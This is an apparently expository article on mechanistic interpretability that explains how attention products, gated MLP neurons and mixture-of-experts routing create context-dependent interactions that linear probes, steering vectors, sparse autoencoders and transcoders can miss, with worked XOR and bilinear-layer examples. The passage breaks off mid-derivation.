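# Multiplicative interactions and conditional computation as obstacles to linear interpretability

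## Where language models multiply and interpretability tools add

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a neural network does by examining its activations (the numbers that pass through the network on a given input) and its weights (the learned numbers that transform them). Its standard tools split an activation into parts, attach a meaning to each part, and treat the activation as the sum of those parts.

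Language models add a great deal, which explains much of the success of interpretability tools, but they also multiply. In a multiplicative interaction, the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In conditional computation, the input determines which of the network's weights are used. Both are common in current language models, and neither fits easily into an explanation made of fixed parts with fixed effects.

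### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that after ℓ layers the vector for a token is

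xₗ = x₀ + Σₖ (attnₖ + mlpₖ), with k running from 1 to ℓ,

where x₀ is the token's starting vector and attnₖ and mlpₖ are the two updates from layer k. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own: every layer takes its input from the stream by a linear projection and returns its output by another.

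Because of that structure, a researcher can split the final vector into the contributions of individual components. The researcher can also multiply out the matrices to work out how strongly an early layer's output feeds a much later layer's input, without running any text through the model. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status, since one could rotate the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behaviour. Anyone looking for meaning in the stream therefore has to look at directions, which may involve all the coordinates.

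At the very end of the model the additive picture is exact. The last step takes the dot product of the final vector x with one learned vector per possible next token, and a softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, spell out the consequence for a pair of candidate words such as "queen" and "king", with learned vectors u₁ and u₀:

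log [P(queen) / P(king)] = x · (u₁ − u₀).

Adding a fixed vector v to x changes the log-odds by v · (u₁ − u₀), regardless of the text. This is not guaranteed anywhere else in the model. A vector added halfway up still has to pass through all the layers above it, where the multiplicative interactions happen.

(The sum also has a blemish. Before each attention module or MLP, the model rescales the stream to a standard size, which means dividing by a number that itself depends on the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, follow the usual practice of leaving this out of the notation, because for any one fixed input the rescaling is just a constant. Across inputs it is not.)

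### Four tools that add

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations, such as whether the text is in French or whether the sentence is about a bridge. Interpretability researchers call such a property a feature when the network represents it. A linear probe has the form σ(w · x + b), where x is the stream's activation vector, the direction w and threshold b come from labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. The number w · x is a linear reading of the stream along w.

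To steer a model, a researcher picks a direction v, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, and adds a multiple of it to the activation x during a run, so that x becomes x + αv. As Lee and colleagues note, this raises the dot product of the activation with v by α‖v‖², whatever x is. Whether the model's behaviour also changes by a constant amount depends on the later layers.

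Probes and steering vectors deal with one chosen feature at a time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find the features without choosing them first. The need arises because many individual neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the network stores more features than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them:

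x ≈ c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ, where z = ReLU(E x + b).

Here E is a learned matrix with one row per dictionary entry, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the zᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. The encoder is not linear, because the ReLU switches features on and off. The reconstruction step is linear because it takes a weighted sum of fixed directions, and one active feature never alters the direction that another contributes.

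An SAE describes what is in an activation and leaves open how the model computed it. *Transcoders*, which have the same shape as SAEs, have a different target. They take the input of an MLP and predict its output:

MLP(x) ≈ c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ, where z = ReLU(E x + b).

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) argues for transcoders because a connection between features found on one prompt may not hold on others. Suppose a researcher finds, on one prompt, that a feature for Polish surnames before an MLP helps activate another feature after it. That prompt alone can't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same, or whether the later feature stays off on some inputs where the Polish-surname feature is active. SAEs on either side of the MLP don't help, because they don't model the MLP between them. A transcoder approximates the MLP on all inputs, so its connections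 describe the computation in general, to the extent that the approximation is good.

*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) gives the resulting rule in a form that shows the assumption plainly. The contribution of feature i in one layer to feature j in a later layer is

zᵢ(x) · (dᵢ · eⱼ),

where eⱼ is the row of the later transcoder's encoder that detects feature j. The first factor varies with the input and measures how active feature i is. The second is a fixed number. Turn feature i up by one unit and the input to feature j moves by the same amount in a poem, a contract or a piece of malware.

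This works for influence that travels straight along the residual stream. Influence that passes through attention depends on which positions the heads attend to, and this attention pattern changes from prompt to prompt. Researchers therefore build attribution graphs, which map which features influenced which others on one prompt, by recording the attention pattern and normalisation constants from the original run and holding them fixed. Barez and colleagues explain that the remaining computation is approximately linear once these are fixed and a transcoder replaces every MLP. That computation is conditional on the recorded attention pattern, which the graph does not explain.

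### Three claims inside one hypothesis

The usual justification for all these tools is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues trace its modern wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others: "Neural networks represent input features as directions in activation space." They found 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025. Many of those papers cite the hypothesis as the reason for using a linear method without testing it.

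In the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, all the features a network uses are linear directions. This is almost certainly false, because some language models, for example, place the days of the week around a circle. In the weak version, only some features need to be linear directions. This is safe to believe and nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that isn't a linear direction doesn't contradict it.

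For the purposes of multiplication, though, a different division matters more. People who say that a representation is linear may mean any of these:

- *Linear readability*: some fixed direction w and threshold b exist such that w · x + b predicts the feature. A successful probe shows this.
- *Additive composition*: the activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, x ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ φᵢ, where only the strengths αᵢ depend on the input. An SAE assumes this.
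- *Constant effect*: changing the strength of a feature by a given amount changes what happens downstream in the same way in every context. A researcher who attaches one behavioural meaning to a steering vector assumes this, and so does anyone who treats a transcoder's connections as complete.

None of these implies the next. In the circle of weekdays, for example, the seven points are the corners of a convex shape, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, and a linear probe for "Monday" can succeed perfectly. Yet the model need not have a Monday direction that it adds in varying amounts, because it represents each day as a position on the circle. Readability holds, but a sum with one direction per weekday is still the wrong description.

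Multiplication allows features to compose additively without having constant effects. An activation can be an exact sum of feature directions, and an SAE can recover every one of them, but the next layer can still multiply two readings of that sum. A complete and correct list of the active features would then omit what each one does in the presence of the others.

Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between forming a representation and using it. Formation concerns whether the path from input to activation makes a feature linearly decodable, and use concerns whether the model's later computation draws on that representation on the path to the output. A probe tests only formation, because it can decode a property that plays no part in producing the output. Evidence of use requires an intervention, such as adding a vector to the activation and observing how the output changes.

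They argue that calling a feature linearly represented or causally used means little without specifying the model M, the location l in the network, the feature f and the data distribution D. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and offset b predict it from the activation xₗ as W xₗ + b, with average error over D below a stated tolerance. It is causally used if a specified intervention on xₗ produces the matching change in the model's output over D.

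Each of the four can change the conclusion. The choice of feature matters in a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes do rather badly at telling whether a square holds a white or a black stone, but very well at telling whether it holds the current player's stone or the opponent's. Location matters because most of the theory applies to the final layer, where linearity is built in, as the log-odds formula shows. Proofs about that layer do not justify linear methods in the middle of the network, where practitioners mostly find their best probes and steering vectors.

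For hidden behaviour, the choice of D matters most. Suppose a feature has one effect in ordinary text and a different effect when a rare second feature is also present. If D contains only ordinary text, the claim that the model uses the feature linearly over D is true and well tested, but it doesn't help with the rare case. Although the survey's definition doesn't require the effect to be constant for inputs outside D, it makes it harder to overlook that those inputs weren't tested.

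### Three places where transformers multiply

The oldest of the multiplications is in attention. Each attention module consists of several heads, and each head has to decide, for the token at position t, how much to draw from every earlier position s. It computes a query vector from the first token and a key vector from the second, and takes their dot product:

score(t, s) = (Q xₜ) · (K xₛ) / √d,

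where Q and K are learned matrices and d is the dimension of the head. Both sides of the product depend on the input. A feature at position s has no fixed effect on the score, because its effect is whatever the query at position t makes it. If the key at s signals "this is a person's name", a query that looks for names turns that into a high score, while a query with no component along that direction turns it into nothing.

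A softmax then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the sum of the vectors O V xₛ, each multiplied by its weight, where V and O are two more learned matrices. Both the weights and the vectors depend on the input, so this is a second product of input-dependent quantities. In Elhage and colleagues' account, Q and K determine where information comes from, while V and O determine what moves and in what form. If the attention weights are held fixed, the head is a linear map, which is why freezing the attention pattern makes an attribution graph much simpler.

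The next multiplication is in the MLP. In early transformers each MLP neuron took one linear reading of the stream and passed it through a nonlinearity such as ReLU. A gated neuron takes two readings, the gate value g = w₁ · x and the up value u = w₂ · x, and multiplies them after bending the first:

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g · σ(g).

The neuron then multiplies a fixed output vector by *a* and adds the result to the residual stream. This design is called SwiGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes GeGLU neurons the same way, except that GeGLU replaces SiLU with a slightly different curve.

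For example, when g = 4, SiLU(g) is about 3.93, so an up value u of 1 gives an activation of about 3.93, and a u of −1 gives about −3.93. When g = −4, SiLU(g) is about −0.07, so a u of 1 gives an activation of about −0.07. A steering vector that raises u by exactly 1 and leaves g unchanged therefore changes the neuron's activation by about 3.93 in the first context but only −0.07 in the second, even though it makes the same change to the residual stream in both.

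When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to 1, so SiLU(g) is close to g. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) calls this stretch, where the gate curve is nearly linear, the open positive tail. In that region the neuron computes roughly g · u, a product of two linear readings, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the activation. A bilinear layer, which drops the nonlinearity, computes exactly g · u everywhere. A transcoder feature applies a ReLU to a single reading, so a transcoder for a gated MLP has to approximate products with a sum of these features.

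The third multiplication brings in conditional computation. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single MLP with many smaller ones, the experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In the formulation of Omi, Sen and Farhadi (2025), in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers*, the router multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and keeps only the highest few. The output of the layer is

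MoE(x) = Σₑ rₑ(x) · FFNₑ(x), summed over the selected experts e,

where FFNₑ(x) is the output of expert e and rₑ(x) is its weight.

The weight rₑ and the selection of experts both depend on the input. The weight scales an expert's output smoothly, much as an attention weight scales a value. When one expert's score falls below another's, however, the selection changes abruptly, and one whole set of weights replaces another in the computation. The router's scores are still a linear function of the residual stream. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, point out that any part of the stream orthogonal to the router's matrix therefore cannot affect the selection at that layer. So the input to the selection is about as easy to interpret as anything in the network. The effects of the selection are harder to interpret, because the same direction in the stream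 is processed by different weights depending on which experts are running.

These mechanisms also combine. The experts in an MoE layer are usually gated MLPs, so each neuron contributes rₑ · SiLU(g) · u, a product of three factors that all depend on the input. These factors are computed from the vector x, which already contains the output of attention heads.

### How common the multiplications are

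Dot-product attention is the defining part of a transformer, so nearly all language models compute attention scores. Many recent models, however, replace most of their attention layers with mechanisms that need less computation. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has 69 layers of a substitute called Kimi Delta Attention and 24 layers of standard attention, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs. These designs still use multiplication, since several of the substitutes have their own gates, and many of the 2026 models in the catalogue also add a gate to their attention layers.

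Gated neurons have become the default in MLPs. The idea dates from 2017, and in 2020 Noam Shazeer showed that gated variants, including SwiGLU, improved transformers. *Prox* (2026) reports that gated units have since largely displaced ReLU and GELU, older designs in which each neuron takes only one reading of its input. It also reports that SwiGLU is the most widely adopted variant, with Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral as examples. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. Google's Gemma family uses GeGLU, another gated variant. One exception is a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model that NVIDIA released in March 2026, whose MLPs have no gate and square the output of a ReLU. But squaring a reading multiplies it by itself, so the effect of a push along that direction still depends on the reading's value before the push.

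Mixture-of-experts (MoE) designs took over more recently, and mostly among large models. Ye and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that all of the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were MoEs. Their claim doesn't cover models whose designs companies keep secret. Raschka's catalogue covers a broader range of models with published designs. As of late November, 71 of its 93 entries dated 2026 are MoEs, and the largest of the other 22 has 33 billion parameters. Small models are still often dense, meaning that all their weights run on every token.

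Routing has become very fine-grained too. Each MoE layer in Kimi K3.1 Pro sends a token to 16 of 896 routed experts, alongside two experts that always run, so the model uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token. There are roughly 7 × 10³³ possible combinations of routed experts in a layer. Most will never occur, but the number gives some idea of how little the layer's weights alone specify what it does to a particular token.

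Do probes, steering vectors, SAEs and transcoders miss context-dependent behaviour because of these products and switches, so that an additive explanation can look complete when it isn't? Or is the problem smaller than the algebra suggests, or a different one?

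## What theory says about products in a linear explanation

The smallest example of the difficulty has four cases, so one can check everything about it by hand. Suppose a model represents two features, a signal s and a context c, as separate directions in its residual stream. Each is either +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and a later layer computes y = c · s. For instance, s could be whether a remark uses kind words, c whether the speaker is sincere, and y whether the remark is friendly:

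| Words (s) | Tone (c) | Friendly? (y) |
|---|---|---|
| kind, +1 | sincere, +1 | yes, +1 |
| kind, +1 | sarcastic, −1 | no, −1 |
| unkind, −1 | sincere, +1 | no, −1 |
| unkind, −1 | sarcastic, −1 | yes, +1 |

Switching s from −1 to +1 raises y by 2 when the tone is sincere and lowers it by 2 when the tone is sarcastic. The average effect of s over a balanced set of texts is therefore zero, although s determines y in every context. A researcher who steered along the direction of s on such a set and averaged the results would conclude that the direction did nothing.

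A linear probe for y does no better if its only inputs are s and c. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the weights that minimise the average squared error of w₁s + w₂c + b. Because s and c average zero and are uncorrelated, the best weight on s is the average of y · s. This equals the average of c · s², which is the average of c, or zero. The weight on c and the constant are likewise zero, so the probe predicts 0 everywhere. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of a deep-learning textbook, works through the same problem with features coded as 0 and 1, called XOR ("exclusive or"). The fitted weights are again zero, and the linear model outputs 0.5 for every input. According to the chapter, the model fails because it must apply a fixed coefficient to each input, so it can't use one input to change the coefficient on the other.

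A probe that only has to get the sign of y right can do a bit better. The rule "friendly if s + c > 1" is correct in three cases out of four. No linear rule gets all four, because any linear score L satisfies L(1,1) + L(−1,−1) = L(1,−1) + L(−1,1). A perfect rule would need both scores on the left to be positive and both on the right to be negative. So for a balanced XOR, the accuracy to beat is 75%, not 50%.

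All of this holds only until the model computes the product y. Once a layer has written y into the residual stream along its own direction, a later probe along that direction reads it perfectly. Something like this happens in language models. The LessWrong post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* reports that linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could decode the XOR of two features even when the model had no apparent use for it. The finding may not be general, since a commenter who tried something similar on another model got over 90% on each of the two features but no more than 75% on their XOR. Another commenter suggested that the model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, for example because both depend on the same attention heads, and that the probe picks up this interference. If that's right, a successful probe for a product shows only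 that the two features interacted somewhere earlier in the model.

### Rare contexts are a separate problem

Suppose the context is instead a gate g that is 1 when open and 0 when closed. The gate is open in 1% of cases, independently of s, and the output is y = g · s. Switching s from −1 to +1 changes y by 2 when the gate is open and by 0 when it is closed, so the average effect is 0.02, a hundredth of the effect when the gate is open. The best linear fit gives s a weight of 0.01 and accounts for 1% of the variance of y.

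There is also a good chance that the researcher never sees the gate open. If it opens in 1% of contexts, a random sample of 100 contexts misses every opening with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Getting that risk below 5% takes 299 contexts, or about three million if the gate opens once in a million contexts.

Only one of these two failures is due to linearity. In a sample without an open gate, y is always 0, so a deep network fitted to that sample would always predict 0, and so would a person who read every text in it. The only remedies are more data or a deliberate search for the condition that opens the gate. Linearity does cause the failure on y = c · s. All four combinations of c and s turn up in any modest sample, but a linear fit fails even on unlimited data. Adding the product c · s as an input repairs it completely.

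The rare gate has both problems, and solving one doesn't solve the other. A linear fit still gives s a weight of 0.01 with unlimited data, and a more flexible model still fits y = 0 if the sample contains no open gates. But a researcher who has found the open-gate contexts and looks only at those will see y = s, which a linear method describes exactly.

Products of continuous quantities can also have rare, extreme values. Hinton (2013) points out in his lecture notes *Learning Multiplicative Interactions* that the product of two Gaussian variables is heavy-tailed, because one variable sets the standard deviation of the other. If both are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their product also has variance 1, but the average of its fourth power is 9, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. A few extreme cases therefore account for more of the variance, and estimates from small samples are less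 stable.

### The interaction effect

There is a standard way to measure how far two features depart from adding up. Let f(a, b) be the model's output with each feature off (0) or on (1), and define the interaction effect as

I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

If f is a constant plus a term for each feature, the terms cancel and I = 0. If f(a, b) = a · b, then I = 1. In the example of friendly remarks, with −1 as "off", I is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the largest possible value for outputs between −1 and +1.

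A researcher who starts with both features off and switches on one at a time measures f(1,0) − f(0,0) and f(0,1) − f(0,0). Adding both differences to the baseline f(0,0) predicts f(1,0) + f(0,1) − f(0,0) for the two features together, which is wrong by exactly I. No calculation can recover I from these measurements, because I depends on f(1,1), which could take any value without changing them.

Some attribution methods do account for the joint output. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls a method complete, relative to a baseline input, if it splits the model's output into contributions from the individual features. Two of the most common methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete. SHAP averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which the features could be added, and Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline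 to the input. For f = a · b with both features on, each method credits a with ½ and b with ½. Both give the same credits for f = a/2 + b/2, which has no interaction, even though turning a off takes the first function to 0 and the second only to ½. The credits include the interaction effect, but they can't be used to tell it apart from two separate effects.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) generalises the point to methods that are complete and linear, where "linear" means that the method treats each feature separately when the model has no interactions. Even for mildly rich classes of models, one can't conclude that a user of such a method predicts the model's behaviour on changed inputs better than random guessing. Strong extra assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm can make that conclusion possible.

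In practice features don't have a natural "off" setting, so researchers often replace a feature's value with one drawn from other inputs. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, define interaction terms for this case. Their decomposition splits any function into an average, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on upwards. For a product of two independent features the pair term is

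(c − E[c]) · (s − E[s]),

where E[·] is the average over the data. In the friendly-remark example both averages are zero, so the pair term is c · s, the entire output. With the rare gate it is 0.99 · s whenever the gate is open. They also define an average interaction over a dataset, which for a product is simply the covariance of the two features. For independent features that covariance is zero, so averaging hides the interaction in the same way that it hid the effect of s.

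In a post that accompanies the paper, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris warn, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!" As a quick check, they suggest ablating several components together (removing or replacing their output), then ablating each one alone, and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. A mismatch proves that some components interact, but doesn't show which ones. A match is weaker evidence of no interaction, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

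The check will often find a mismatch for reasons unrelated to gates. A classifier still labels a long French sentence as French if one word is replaced with an English word, but not if all of them are. With two words, either of which is enough for the label, f(1,1), f(1,0) and f(0,1) are all 1 and f(0,0) is 0, so I = −1. Another example is a set of backup attention heads in a small language model, which copy a name into the answer only when the heads that normally do so are disabled. A large interaction effect rules out a purely additive explanation but does little to identify the mechanism.

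The number of possible interactions is a problem too. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The three factors multiplied in a mixture-of-experts neuron may also each depend on many features.

### A product is linear in the right coordinates

For a bilinear layer, though, the interactions have a simple form. Take one neuron that multiplies two readings of a two-dimensional input:

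(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂) = a₁b₁ · x₁² + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁) · x₁x₂ + a₂b₂ · x₂².

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². So the neuron is a linear function of the products of the input's coordinates, and a linear probe that receives those products as inputs can match it exactly. The same expansion works in any number of dimensions.

Adding products of coordinates as inputs makes a linear probe much larger. An input with d coordinates has d squares and d(d − 1)/2 products of different coordinates, for a total of d(d + 1)/2. For a residual stream of width 4,096, that is about 8.4 million products. A probe with 8.4 million weights can fit almost any set of labels on a few thousand examples, so its success would prove very little.

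Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, writes the expansion for a whole layer. The layer computes (W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Output i is then

yᵢ = Σⱼ Σₖ Bᵢⱼₖ xⱼ xₖ, where Bᵢⱼₖ = (W₁)ᵢⱼ (W₂)ᵢₖ.

The three-way array B is fixed after training, so we can tell which pairs of inputs can interact, and how strongly, without running the model.

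The expansion is much easier to manage when written in terms of features. If the input is a sum of feature directions, x = Σᵢ αᵢ dᵢ, the output is a sum over pairs of active features, and each pair's contribution is proportional to αᵢαⱼ. Fifty active features give 1,275 pairs, counting each feature's pair with itself. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) also uses this sparsity, and decomposes the interactions for a chosen output direction into eigenvectors. An additive list of features is still useful for describing the interactions, but it isn't the whole explanation.

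Sharkey applies the algebra to a one-layer transformer, extending the framework of Elhage and colleagues, which had left out MLPs because they were too hard to analyse. If the attention patterns are treated as given, the bilinear MLP's output is a sum of terms. Each of the MLP's two readings can get its information directly from the token or through an attention head, and there is one term for each combination. With 12 heads, each reading has 13 possible sources, so there are 169 terms.

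Depth undoes much of this convenience, because the exact polynomial for a deep bilinear network has too many terms to write out. *Multilinear Operator Networks* (2024) proves that a block of two multiplicative layers captures interactions up to the fourth degree, which are products of up to four input values. Each further layer can double the degree. At width 4,096, there are about 12 trillion distinct fourth-degree products. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, this exponential growth was the obstacle that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, met when it tried to split ordinary networks into terms of different orders.

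SwiGLU neurons only approximate this form. Their output is close to the product g · u when the gate value g is large and positive, but only about half of it near g = 0. In between, the gate function adds higher-order terms.

### What multiplication makes easy to express

Why do designers use multiplication if it complicates interpretation? Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, treat gating, attention and hypernetworks (networks that generate the weights of another network) as variations on one formula. Given an input x and a context z, a multiplicative layer computes

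f(x, z) = zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b,

where W is a three-way array of weights, U and V are matrices and b is a constant vector. One can group the terms as (zᵀW + V)x + (zᵀU + b). Read this way, the context selects a weight matrix and an offset, and the layer applies them to x. Gating is the special case in which the generated matrix is diagonal, so that the context only rescales each coordinate. This makes conditional computation look less like a separate phenomenon: a router picks from a short menu of weights, where a multiplicative layer varies them continuously.

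"Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them" proves that replacing the linear layers of a ReLU network with multiplicative ones strictly enlarges the set of functions the network can represent exactly. For example, a single multiplicative unit computes x² exactly, while a ReLU network can only approximate it because the network's graph consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. The paper acknowledges that this result isn't of great significance on its own, since a big enough ReLU network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes.

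Jayakumar and colleagues' experiment on parameter counts is more informative. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and small multiplicative networks, on three functions of two vectors: their sum, one vector gated by the other, and their dot product. They counted the parameters each type of network needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.1. For gating and dot products, the number seemed to grow exponentially with the dimension for the ReLU network and grew quadratically for the multiplicative network. For sums, the ReLU network needed fewer parameters.

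Training produced that exponential growth, but ReLU networks don't strictly need it. Since xz = ((x + z)² − (x − z)²)/4, a dot product is a weighted sum of one-dimensional squares, and a ReLU network can approximate each square with a moderate number of straight pieces. The total grows polynomially with the dimension. Multiplication still had a large advantage in what training found, which is what matters for a trained model. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) adds theoretical support by showing that, under typical assumptions, a network whose weights depend on the context can need far fewer parameters than one that receives the context as an extra input.

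The gain carried over to language modelling. When Jayakumar and colleagues added multiplicative input and output embeddings to an LSTM, an older type of language model, its test perplexity on the WikiText-103 dataset fell from 36.7 to 30.3 (lower is better), though its parameter count also rose from 88 to 110 million. If products are an efficient way to make one piece of information depend on another, we should expect training to use them for that. This is a reason to look for context-dependent behaviour in gates and attention scores, but it doesn't show how common that behaviour is.

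### Switching between experts

Routing adds a combinatorial problem. A mixture-of-experts layer that sends each token to 8 of 128 experts has 128!/(8! · 120!) possible sets of experts, about 1.4 trillion, so training on a trillion tokens couldn't cover them all. The 128 rows of the router's matrix can be linearly independent in a stream with thousands of dimensions, and if they are, then for every set there is some activation vector that selects it.

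The layer is easier to understand than this count suggests, however. Its output is always a weighted sum of 8 of the same 128 experts, so the 1.4 trillion combinations aren't unrelated functions. There are still too many combinations to test every one.

The other problem concerns gradients, which many attribution methods use to estimate how the output would respond to a small change. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the simplest kind of routing, in which each token goes only to the expert with the highest score. A small change in x usually doesn't change which expert that is, so the gradient is just that expert's gradient and contains no term for the choice. Where two experts tie for the highest score, the gradient doesn't exist.

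For example, suppose expert 1 outputs s, expert 2 outputs −s, and the router chooses expert 1 when some reading r is positive. The layer again computes c · s, where c is the sign of r. At r = 0.01 the gradient with respect to r is zero, but lowering r by 0.02 reverses the output. Integrated Gradients also misses the effect. If r moves from −1 to +1 while s stays at 1, the output rises by 2, but the gradient along the path is zero except at a single point. The attributions therefore sum to 0, and completeness does not hold. An ablation that sets r to a negative value and reruns the layer reveals the effect, but only if the researcher thinks to change r.

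Routing to several experts makes the jump smaller. When one expert replaces another, the two have equal weights, so the output jumps by that weight times the difference between their outputs. With eight selected experts whose weights sum to at most 1, the lowest-ranked one has a weight of at most 1/8. The gradient also includes the smooth changes in the selected experts' weights, but it still contains nothing about the ninth-ranked expert's output, because the model never ran that expert.

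Routing is not always hard to understand. Nandakumar and colleagues prove that a one-layer mixture-of-experts transformer can send each of several factual tasks to a separate expert. In their construction, one attention head extracts the sentence template ("★ is in ★") and another extracts the subject ("Paris"). The router uses the template to choose the expert that stores the relevant facts, so a researcher could identify the context from the router's choice. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but in their experiments on synthetic data, training with the usual objectives alone matched tasks to experts much less clearly than training with objectives that explicitly rewarded the match.

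### Networks without gates have interactions too

There is an obvious objection to blaming multiplication for all this: ordinary ReLU networks also make features interact. One ReLU neuron is enough. ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, so its interaction effect is 1, the same as for a · b. Two neurons solve the friendly-remark example, since

c · s = ReLU(c + s) + ReLU(−c − s) − 1

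in all four cases. The textbook chapter likewise solves XOR exactly with two hidden ReLU units. Researchers have been looking for such interactions for years. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, developed a method for finding them in plain feedforward networks, and *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) measures pairwise departures from additivity in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which has no gated neurons.

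As the objection says, removing gates wouldn't make a model additive, but products do have some properties of their own. The two-neuron formula matches c · s at the four corners but goes wrong when the strengths vary. At c = −1 and s = 2, it gives 0 instead of −2. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) gives the general reason. A ReLU network is linear within each of many regions, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and it can't equal a true product on any region with an interior. It can only approximate one with many small linear pieces. Two features don't interact within a single piece, whereas in a bilinear layer their interaction is the same at every point.

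Products can also reverse a feature's effect within a single neuron. Opening a gated neuron's gate raises its activation when the up value is positive and lowers it when the up value is negative, so these effects can cancel in an average over contexts. Context can suppress a feature's effect on a ReLU neuron by switching the neuron off, but it cannot reverse the effect. A ReLU layer needs at least two neurons with opposing outputs to do that.

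Like expert routing, a ReLU layer selects which of its weights affect its output, but it does so continuously, because each neuron switches off where its activation is already zero. An expert generally has a nonzero output when another replaces it, so the layer's output can jump.

These differences may matter less for explaining a single prompt. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) describe both attention and MLPs as selecting among stored values. They freeze these selections, much as attribution graphs freeze the attention pattern, to get a linear graph for one input. Interaction scores computed from this graph predict the effects of ablations in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the example of the friendly remark, freezing c gives y = s when the tone is sincere and y = −s when it is sarcastic. Both graphs are correct, but one has to compare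 them to learn that the tone reverses the meaning.

Sharkey ranks bilinear layers as easier to explain on all inputs than ReLU layers. One can think of a ReLU layer as multiplying its readings Wx by a mask of ones and zeros, and in general the only way to find the mask is to run the layer on the input. A bilinear layer instead multiplies by W₁x, which is a linear function of the input. Unlike a single bilinear layer, which has only pairwise interactions, a ReLU layer can also contain interactions that studying pairs of features would not reveal. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is nonzero only when all three are 1, so when any one of them is 0, the other two have an interaction effect of zero.

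Removing the gate's nonlinearity might not reduce performance much. Sharkey cites Shazeer's finding that, in models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers did at least as well per parameter as ReLU or GELU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. Sharkey considered it an empirical question whether anyone can use the simpler algebra to understand a trained network.

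## Experiments on toy models and on networks built from bilinear layers

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues tested whether the simpler algebra of bilinear layers helps with trained networks in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They trained image classifiers and small language models with bilinear layers, then tried to work out from the weights what those layers had learned. They start from the three-way array B of pairwise interaction strengths. An array with three indices is hard to read, so they pick one output direction u, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, and add up the array along it:

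Qⱼₖ = Σᵢ uᵢ Bᵢⱼₖ.

Q is an ordinary matrix with one row and one column per input, and the layer's output along u is xᵀQx. Since xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ are the same number, only the sum Qⱼₖ + Qₖⱼ affects the output, so one can replace both entries by their average. That makes Q symmetric. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of length 1, and in terms of these the output is

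xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ · x)².

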